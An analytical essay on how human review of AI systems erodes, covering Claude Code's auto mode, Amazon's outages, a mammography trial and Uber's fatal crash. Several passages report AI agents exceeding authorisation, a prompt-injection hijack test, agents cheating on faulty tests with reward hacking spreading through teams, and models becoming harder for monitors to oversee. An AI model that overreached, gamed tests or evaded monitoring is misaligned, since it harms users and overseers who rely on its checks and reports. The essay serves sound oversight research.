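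Testers were also less likely to refuse dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would produce this difference, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If Anthropic didn't choose the timing at random, the late group may also have included more people who click quickly. Most testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts.

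The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a deleted folder in a test environment wouldn't have affected them. Some may have noticed the danger and approved the action anyway. They knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, but not that the evaluation concerned approvals. Anthropic also makes the product, so it had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode was safe. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well a programmer would protect their own company's database.

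Yan's participants did much better, although they weren't programmers. They had only 18 actions to review, at about 8 seconds each, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Seven of the actions were overreaching, so participants had good reason to expect trouble. Prompts in Claude Code are much more like those in Anthropic's experiment, where most commands are routine and dangerous ones are rare. Still, the comparison suggests that how well people review depends heavily on what they have to review.

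The classifier's 89% is also limited evidence, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In a test Anthropic ran in March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

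Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, however, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. Another AI model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

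Trajectory Labs, an outside company, used prompt injection to try to hijack three Claude models in auto mode. It made 720 attempts on each model, and none succeeded. But even with all permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had little room to improve the result.

### The change of default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a preview that users had to turn on. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in May and to all Claude Code users in July. Anthropic later renamed the "default" mode, which asks the user for approval, to "Manual". On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use special settings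 for American health-privacy law. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

On one reading, Anthropic replaced a check that had stopped working with one that works better. By the experiment's figures, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. The agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode for the same number to get through. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command, which restores a check those users had removed.

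On the other reading, the change removes people further from the process. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who approves every action carefully. It was meant for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts". The classifier had improved, but the standard had also dropped from careful review to what people were actually doing. The greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines changed in a similar way, with each new interval looking only modestly longer than the last.

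The lower standard is defensible because prompts offer no protection if nobody reads them. But the new default most affects the careful minority, whose behavior is hidden in an average. Someone who read every prompt and had never changed the settings will now stop getting most prompts unless they switch back. Users who had set bypass mode as their default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to change.

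Auto mode also checks fewer actions than the prompts did. The original settings required approval for every file write. In auto mode, most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review by a person or the classifier, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user can inspect and reverse these edits later, so the risk may be small, but more of the checking happens after the fact. Colleagues may also have more to check, since users at the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests.

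That extra output is a reason to adopt auto mode even if it's no safer, and it resembles the cost gradient in Rasmussen's model. But the August change was an explicit decision. Anthropic announced it a week ahead and published reasons and data that critics can dispute. It also advised users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The users' behaviour looks more like drift. They clicked faster and wrote rules to save time, and the prompts became less useful though nobody had decided they should. Anthropic then cited that decline as a reason to change the default, but it had also tested a replacement.

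### Brandwine's case against relying on the approver

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and engineer at Amazon Security, argues that human oversight of an AI agent's actions will always decay. In June 2026 remarks reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says that people asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. He connects this with the normalization of deviance.

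Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that human review gets worse over time, but not that it starts out good, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Yu and colleagues found better evidence of a slow decline. The people they followed approved more of the agents' pull requests as they gained experience.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs show which employee it acted for, and whoever deployed it is responsible for any damage. Amazon also limits what each agent can do, with fixed bans on destructive actions and narrower permissions for each task. Accountability may make employees think harder about how much access to give an agent, but it can't stop a deletion in progress, and the person held responsible may never have seen the command. IBM also prefers accountability to a human in the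 loop, and warns that having a human in the loop can become "liability laundering". The same could happen at a company that holds employees responsible for agents they have no practical way to control.

Nobody seems to have published a reply that names Brandwine, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) defend a competing position in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that people often oversee agents badly, and add that long use of AI erodes the skills oversight requires. But they put much of the blame on how developers design and deploy agents. They want developers to consider the needs of human overseers as important as the agents' abilities.

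The disagreement is partly about whether better prompts and working conditions would restore people's attention. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this because it compared only one kind of prompt with a classifier. A fairer test of Mitchell and colleagues' view would also include people who see fewer prompts, with a plain explanation in each prompt of what the command will do and whether they can undo it.

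Amazon still uses human approval in some places. Its Bedrock Agents service lets developers require a user's confirmation before an agent acts. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company also added reviews by senior engineers after incidents linked to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The extra reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer examining one finished change is doing a very different task from a programmer answering the 200th prompt of the day.

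## When less human review is justified

The reviews that Amazon added take up senior engineers' time, and whether they are worth it depends on how often the AI-assisted code is wrong. The drift account offers little help with that question because Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook studied hazards, such as a ferry flooding through open doors, that stayed much the same while people's precautions weakened.

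AI systems have improved quickly. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the best system solved fewer than 5% of the problems in 2023. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that leading systems now solve well over 90% on a human-checked version of the test. Improvement like this moves the safety boundary outward, so a team that reviews less may still widen its safety margin. Someone who measured only the amount of review would wrongly conclude that such a team was drifting toward the boundary.

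Involving a person doesn't always improve the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial, and the doctors were consulting the model, not checking its finished answers, but it is still some evidence against assuming that more human involvement is always safer.

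### How reliable the AI would have to become

The reviewer with 400 minutes a day shows how large the improvement has to be. With 20 documents at 20 minutes each, and errors in 5% of them, about 0.14 errors escape each day. With 40 documents at ten minutes each, the reviewer misses 37% of the errors instead of 14%. In general,

escaped errors per day = documents × error rate × share of errors missed

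To keep the result at 0.14 with 40 documents, the AI system's error rate has to fall to 0.135 / (40 × 0.368), or about 0.9%, which is less than a fifth of what it was.

| Daily workload | Share of errors missed | Highest error rate that keeps escapes at 0.14 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 documents, 20 minutes each | 14% | 5% |
| 40 documents, 10 minutes each | 37% | 0.9% |
| 40 documents, unread | 100% | 0.34% |
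| 400 documents, 1 minute each | 90% | 0.037% |
| 400 documents, unread | 100% | 0.034% |

The third row supports the case for less review. If the error rate fell below 0.34%, the team could stop reading its 40 documents and let through no more errors than it did at the start. The last two rows are nearly the same because a one-minute check catches so few errors.

These figures hold the daily number of escaped errors constant. A customer who receives one document may care more about the chance that it is wrong. By that standard, an error rate of 1.8% would be low enough for 40 documents at ten minutes each. The team would then let through twice as many errors a day, spread over twice as many documents. Neither standard accounts for how much harm each error does. If the remaining errors each did twice as much harm, the 0.9% limit would have to drop to about 0.46%.

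Showing that the error rate has fallen far enough also takes a lot of reading. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.9%, a reviewer who never misses an error would have to read about 325 randomly chosen documents and find no errors. For 0.037%, the number is about 8,000. A team that wants to make a larger cut in its review therefore has to read more documents first.

### A trial that cut the reading by 44%

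Swedish researchers tested AI-supported reading of mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening, before recommending less human review. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists examine every scan, which is called double reading. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, a commercial system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44.2% drop in workload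 that Sánchez gives. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show that fewer were missed. The closest thing to an escaped error here is an interval cancer, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

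*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to rule out a serious increase, which the researchers had defined as 20%. Their results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they narrowly met that limit.

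The raw counts suggest another reason for caution. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than in the other group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Many of the other 65 or so may have been cancers that would have appeared later, which screening is meant to find early, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is more confident that the extra detections helped patients, because most of the tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

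Even with these doubts, this is much better evidence than most organisations have when they reduce human review. The trial compared the lighter check with the full one over the same period and followed the women for two years, long enough for many missed cancers to appear. It supports removing the second reader from most scans, but it didn't test removing the first, because a radiologist still read every scan.

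### New versions and new machines

A trial measures one system in one setting, and both can change. The MASAI trial used Transpara, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A newer version, 2.1, became available for clinical use in December 2024, two years after the trial stopped enrolling women.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans, whose outcomes they already knew. The newer version was better overall. It gave the top risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the older one. But while 58 cancers moved up to the top score, 11 moved down from it. Under the MASAI rule, those 11 scans would have gone from two readers to one.

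The interval cancers show more clearly why totals can mislead. Of the 200 cancers, 23 moved up to the top score in the newer version and 24 moved down from it. Nearly a quarter had therefore switched groups, though the number with the top score only fell from 90 to 89. Radiologists who had learned where the older version tended to fail would have to learn this again for the newer one.

Changing the mammography machine can affect an AI system's performance more than updating its software. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a different commercial system on scans from a Swiss screening programme. With the same threshold for flagging a scan, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips ones. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 48% to 81%.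 Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised the Philips figure to 77.1%.

The system flagged only 5.0% of scans from the Philips machines, compared with 23.5% from the Siemens machines. A clinic manager who saw so few flags could reasonably have thought that the patients were healthy and the system was working well. Google's mammography system needed a similar adjustment when it ran at 12 British sites without affecting patients' care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live data had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

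In Rasmussen's terms, each of these changes can move the safety boundary while the perceived boundary stays where the last test put it. A company that tests an AI system on short English contracts and then uses it for long German ones has made the same kind of change as a clinic that buys a new scanner.

### Errors that a second AI system won't catch

Many organisations reduce human review by adding an AI reviewer. If the reviewer shares the faults of the AI that wrote the output, it can miss that AI's errors, and this problem can grow as the writing AI improves.

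Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. Forty are slips, such as a wrong date, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them. The other ten come from a misunderstanding of the task that the reviewer shares, so it catches none of them. The reviewer misses 14 errors in total. A person then catches half of those, leaving 7.

Now a new version of the first system makes 4 slips but still makes the same 10 misunderstandings. Its errors have fallen from 50 to 14, so the company decides it no longer needs the person. The AI reviewer lets through 0.4 slips and all 10 misunderstandings, so 10.4 errors escape, up from 7. If the company had kept the person, 5.2 would have escaped.

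The result depends on the improvement not reducing the shared errors. If the new version had also halved the misunderstandings, only 5.4 errors would have escaped without the person, fewer than before. A company therefore needs to know which errors remain, as well as how many. People can also miss the same things an AI system misses. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people did even worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than on those it blocked.

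An AI system's error rate can also depend on the other systems around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of agents in teams that could see a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. The models and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases, so a company that tested single agents and then deployed a team could badly misjudge how much checking it needed.

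Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too, although the record nearly always labelled it as rejected. The reviewer would presumably stop most of these copies as well. The danger is greater for teams that rely on automated tests, because the cheats were originally accepted for passing a faulty test.

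The figure of 325 documents assumes that errors occur independently, so it is also unreliable when cheating spreads. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A clean sample from one group of agents would be little evidence that the next group is clean.

These results don't give a rate for ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Switching models could make a team much safer or much less safe, even if the two models did equally well alone.

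### Reviewers with less practice and less to go on

The calculations so far also assume that people keep catching the same share of errors as errors become rarer. Research on automation suggests that people detect a system's failures less well when it seldom fails, so a better system can make its supervisor more complacent. If the reviewer's catch rate at ten minutes a document fell from 63% to 50%, the AI system's error rate would have to fall below about 0.7%, instead of 0.9%.

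Reviewers may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study had no randomised control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

The World Economic Forum article calls the general form of this worry the oversight paradox. People stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising the work themselves, but the system takes over that work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may lose the ability to notice what a draft has left out.

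The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that better AI makes the whole process less safe. At worst, skill loss reduces a reviewer's catch rate to zero, and the table gives the error rates at which even that would be tolerable. Skill loss matters more when the AI system stops working or gets worse, because the organisation may then have nobody who can do the job.

Errors can also become harder to see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how easily a monitor could catch an advanced model doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI system that reads the model's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible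 reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This matters most for deliberate misbehaviour by an agent. A wrong figure in a report is just as visible whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. But if the check depends on reading that reasoning, a model could make fewer errors while the check caught a smaller share of them. A company that measured only the drop in errors would overestimate its safety margin.

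### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving test programme cut human oversight without anything like the Swedish evidence. Until the autumn of 2017, each test vehicle carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take control. The other used a laptop to follow the vehicle's path and label unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat and installed a tablet that made the labelling easier. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber called this an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles.

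About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of the vehicles killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react in time to prevent it.

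The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. It found that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and taken away a layer of protection.

Other safeguards were already weak, and each gap made the operator's attention more important. Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Uber's own system was designed not to use emergency braking just to lessen the impact of a crash it could no longer prevent, and relied on the operator to act. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

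The tablet was a good reason to think that one person could do the labelling, but not that one person could watch the road as reliably as two. The NTSB describes the second operator as another chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver of their duties. Having a colleague in the next seat would also make it harder for an operator to stream a television show. Managers who list only a reviewer's official tasks can miss these benefits.

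The NTSB did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented this crash, and someone working on a laptop might have been looking down too. Its findings about staffing are a judgment about risk, with no comparison of crash rates before and after Uber removed the second operator. Uber seems to have had no such comparison either when it made that decision. It had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each vehicle again, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

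### Telling a justified reduction from drift

The Swedish trial and the Uber crash suggest four tests for any reduction in human review. Someone should have deliberately decided on the reduction, and they should have measured the outcome that matters. That measurement should apply to the system now in use, and the organisation should be able to reverse the reduction.

The silent approvals at the company that set out to double its output would fail the first test, because apparently nobody decided on them. But a decision alone doesn't justify less review. Uber decided to remove its second operator, and the Norwegian Railway Administration decided to drop the guard's signal check before the collision at Åsta.

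Uber's case is weakest on the second test. The outcome that mattered was how often a vehicle did something dangerous and nobody stopped it, but the company's reasons concerned labelling and the number of vehicles on the road. The outcome also has to be close to the actual harm, which rules out approval rates and revert rates. The OpenAI team that made human review optional published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether its decision would pass this test.

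Applied strictly, the third test would rule out almost everything, because nobody can run a two-year trial for every update. When Gommers and colleagues published their final results in January 2026, the newer version of the software had already been available for more than a year. Larsen and colleagues' method is a reasonable compromise. Running a new version on old cases with known outcomes takes far less time and shows which cases it now handles differently, but it can't show how people will behave when they work with the new version. Larger changes, such as moving from single agents to teams, need a fresh test with people reviewing as they normally would.

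The step is reversible only if the organisation can restore the check and can undo, or at least limit, the harm done in the meantime. Restoring the check requires people who still have the time and skill to do it. Uber could put a second person back in the car, but somebody had already died. A team that stops reviewing changes to an internal tool can usually undo or limit the harm much more easily. Where the harm would be permanent, the evidence on the other tests has to be stronger, because the organisation can't learn safely from its mistakes.

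A reduction may prove harmless despite failing one of these tests, or go wrong despite passing them all. Each new step also needs its own evidence. In screening, an obvious next step would be to leave the scans with the lowest risk scores unread. In the Norwegian data, leaving scores 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two-thirds of the scans from review. With the older version of the software, those scans included 32 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found, and with the newer version only 10, so the boundary of safe operation seems to have moved outward. But in the MASAI trial at least one radiologist read every woman's scan, so its results can't show whether leaving some scans unread would be safe.

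## Ways to stop or slow the drift

A clinic that moves from two readers to one for good reasons still has a limited budget and a queue, so the remaining reader stays under pressure to work faster. Rasmussen described three ways an organisation can respond to this kind of pressure: widen the safety margin, run campaigns that remind people of the boundary, or make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

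He favoured the third. A campaign helps only while it lasts, and he expected people to use up a wider margin by adapting to it. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding a very large margin, which is "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure".

### What people do with a wider margin

Risk compensation means responding to a safety improvement by taking more risk. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger version, risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to its usual level. Rasmussen cites studies that found compensation after drivers got anti-lock brakes and cyclists got separate paths. The brake study compared Munich taxis with and without the new brakes, and the two groups had about the same number of accidents.

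Rasmussen suspected that risk homeostasis might be an artefact of studying behaviour through accidents and errors. In his view, drivers respond to how the car handles and whether they still feel in control, not to risk in the abstract. Researchers also dispute how much of a safety gain people offset by behaving less cautiously. Seat belts have saved many lives, which could hardly have happened if drivers always offset the whole benefit.

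Managers can use up a margin even if no reviewer's attitude to risk changes. Take the reviewer who has 400 minutes a day to check documents, 5% of which contain errors. Suppose a new tool highlights doubtful passages, so the reviewer finds errors twice as fast and the chance of catching one in t minutes becomes 1 − exp(−t/5).

| How the reviewer works | Documents a day | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape a day |
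|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, 10 minutes each | 40 | 63% | 0.74 |
| Tool, 10 minutes each | 40 | 86% | 0.27 |
| Tool, 7 minutes each | 57 | 75% | 0.70 |
| Tool, 5 minutes each | 80 | 63% | 1.47 |

With five minutes of checking per document, each document gets as good a check as it did before the tool, but the team misses twice as many errors because there are twice as many documents. With seven minutes, the team produces over 40% more and still misses slightly fewer errors. A team could decide how to divide the saved time between extra output and checking before it installs the tool, when nobody depends on the extra output yet.

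### Letting reviewers see the boundary

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes what a visible boundary might look like for someone overseeing AI agents. Passi and Singh did fieldwork for Data & Society, an American research institute, in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to classify whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or swinging at each moment. The lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, checked the analysis with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. Another graph showed the leg's speed, with a dotted line at the cutoff between standing and swinging. Ryo could quickly see from these graphs whether the analysis still matched how a fly walks, although neither showed everything the agent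 had done.

A complete log can be too long to be of much use. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. Checking their steps would have meant reading 7,230 words.

Even a good graph won't show every error. For example, some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. An agent that confuses the two can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph will still look plausible.

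For an AI-drafted contract, a comparable aid might list every sum and date beside the passage it came from. But under time pressure, people may read the aid instead of the contract, as the Danish general practitioner read only the heading of each scan report. Reviewers could also practise on old drafts with known errors to learn how fast they can read before they start missing errors. Krasnovsky's method of measuring the distance to a limit could help software teams, if someone first established how close the limit is to real failure.

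### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Rasmussen explains that designers of nuclear plants deal with accidents too rare to learn from by using several independent protections. These should almost never all fail together, but the designers assume that staff can measure how often each one fails during normal operation. Planting errors in AI outputs allows a similar test of human reviewers.

Airports test screeners with false threat images. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that it was a test. The false images also make threats seem less rare, which may help people notice them. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image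 in a hundred did.

For AI outputs, the test could work like this:

1. Someone outside the review team changes a draft so that it contains a serious error.
2. The draft goes into the ordinary queue.
3. The system records whether the reviewer catches the error.
4. If the reviewer approves the draft, the system withdraws it before it takes effect and shows the reviewer what they missed.

Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts used planted commands in a similar way and revealed a weakness that nobody could have detected from an overall approval rate.

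Planted errors can reveal a decline in review quickly, whereas waiting for real accidents to reveal it could take years. If ten reviewers each receive one planted error a day for 20 working days, the team gets 200. A team that catches 90% will find about 180 of them, and a team that has slipped to 70% will find about 140. That difference is very unlikely to be chance. One person's score is much less precise. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate between about 36% and 81%, so a month's results are not enough to rank individuals.

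Planting one draft with a deliberate error for every 40 documents adds 2.5% to the workload, which gives managers a reason to plant fewer. They may also plant easier errors, especially if their bonuses depend on the team's score. Reviewers can also learn to recognise the planted drafts. Basing the planted errors on ones that reviewers missed in the past would make the drafts harder to recognise, but it would still leave out kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

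### Auditing what reviewers have approved

A random audit can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant as a test. A second person rereads a random sample of approved items, preferably without knowing that they were approved or by whom. For example, US rules for cervical smear tests require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that staff have judged negative.

Some audits also need to cover how the AI system reached its answer. In another task that Passi and Singh describe, an agent had to compare how flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. Ryo's team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps,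 and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

The laboratory exists to test agents, so its staff had more reason to look closely than most reviewers do. The case shows that a correct output can hide a bad method, but it does not show how often that happens at work.

Audits are easy to cut because they often find nothing. If 2% of approved items contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 13% of the time. A manager may respond to a clean sample by auditing only 50 items next month. The Clapham wire count was also a second check that looked unnecessary on most days. An organisation can slow this drift by fixing the sample size in advance and requiring evidence for any cut. It can also audit the approval records to see whether a person opened each item.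 At the London startup Manji studied, an AI agent approved items through somebody's account.

### Limits on workload and on failures

A cap on the number of items per reviewer protects the time available for each item. American rules let a laboratory worker examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. The hospital in the neuroradiology study was considering a similar limit for scans.

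A cap also needs a rule for the documents above it. For the reviewer with 400 minutes and no new tool, a cap of 20 documents instead of 40 reduces escaped errors from 0.74 a day to 0.14, provided the other 20 wait or go to a colleague. If they go out unread, 1.14 errors escape a day, more than if the reviewer had checked all 40.

Teams can also stay within a cap on the number of items while each item gets larger. At the company that set out to double its output, pull requests grew so much that a cap of 20 pull requests a day would have allowed about 700 changed lines at first and 1,220 later. A cap on lines or expected reading time would be harder to get around, though managers may still come to treat the maximum as the normal workload.

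A failure allowance limits how much a system may fail instead of how much work it does. Software engineers at Google popularized the idea as an "error budget". A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in 30 days. If it uses up those minutes, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. This gives people under pressure to release quickly a reason to prevent failures.

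A team that reviews AI outputs might allow three serious escaped errors a month and return to full review after a fourth. Because such small numbers vary a lot by chance, a team that averages two escaped errors a month will still exceed the allowance in about 14% of months. If the average doubles to four, it will exceed the allowance in only 57% of months. The team will therefore sometimes return to full review when nothing has changed, which makes the next request for an exception sound reasonable. Exceptions can then become routine, as NASA's waivers for the O-rings did.

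The allowance also gives people a reason not to record errors, and errors that nobody notices don't count toward it. Counting errors found by random audits would help with both problems. If a single error could kill someone, though, the team needs to stop after a near miss, because people may have died by the time the allowance runs out.

### Authority to give up output

These limits are effective only if someone can stop the work and accept the delay. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an AI agent, withdraw its access, require it to repeat a task, or contest an output before anyone relies on it. They want organisations to treat this oversight as part of the job, with time and training, instead of adding it informally to a full workload.

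Useful authority reverses the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers faced, so that a person can stop first and look for proof afterwards.

Cost pressure can weaken reviewers' authority to stop work, even if the rule that grants it doesn't change. If a reviewer delays a release over a false alarm and then gets a poor appraisal, colleagues will learn not to do the same. An organisation can check for this by recording how often people stop the work and how their managers respond. Some unnecessary stops are a good sign, because if every stop turns out to be justified, people may be waiting until they are certain, and some will wait too long.

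### What Amazon restored after its outages

Some organisations have restored review after a failure, as Uber did after the crash in Tempe. Amazon has also restored some review, though how much is far less certain than many reports suggest.

The clearest case comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. One of its systems was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by GeekWire. The newspaper's sources linked the interruption to Kiro, an AI coding agent. Amazon instead attributes it to misconfigured access controls, which it says can cause trouble with any developer tool. But it confirms that it then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems.

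A more famous case followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies having such a requirement, and in its own statement Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. Wharton's account, in which Amazon added reviews by senior engineers, is therefore disputed.

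Two second-hand reports based on internal documents describe a different measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary restrictions on about 335 critical retail systems, meant to add "controlled friction" to changes. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. This rule could be consistent with Amazon's denial if it covered every change to those systems, whether or not anyone had used AI.

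The role of AI in the outages is also disputed. According to the *Financial Times*, a draft document for the meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference beforehand. That person might have been removing an embarrassing fact or correcting a mistake.

A 90-day reset resembles the safety campaigns Rasmussen warned about, so its long-term value depends on what replaces it. The internal documents did include a promise of more lasting safeguards. But the pressure for output has continued, and Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, which could leave fewer people to review changes.

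*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) shares a memo that recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes. The memo calls measures such as counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", but says they correlate well with the results that matter. Counting reviews rewards engineers more for two quick reviews than for one careful one. The memo relies on engineers' sense of ownership to prevent such effects, and that sense of ownership has to withstand the pressure to review quickly every day.

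### Whether a legal duty can secure real review

A law can continue to counter the drift after a company's own campaign against it has ended. It also applies to competitors, so a company that reviews carefully is less likely to lose business to one that doesn't. The European Union's AI Act is an important test of this because its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants.

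Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand each system's limits, detect malfunctions, and override the output or stop the system. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

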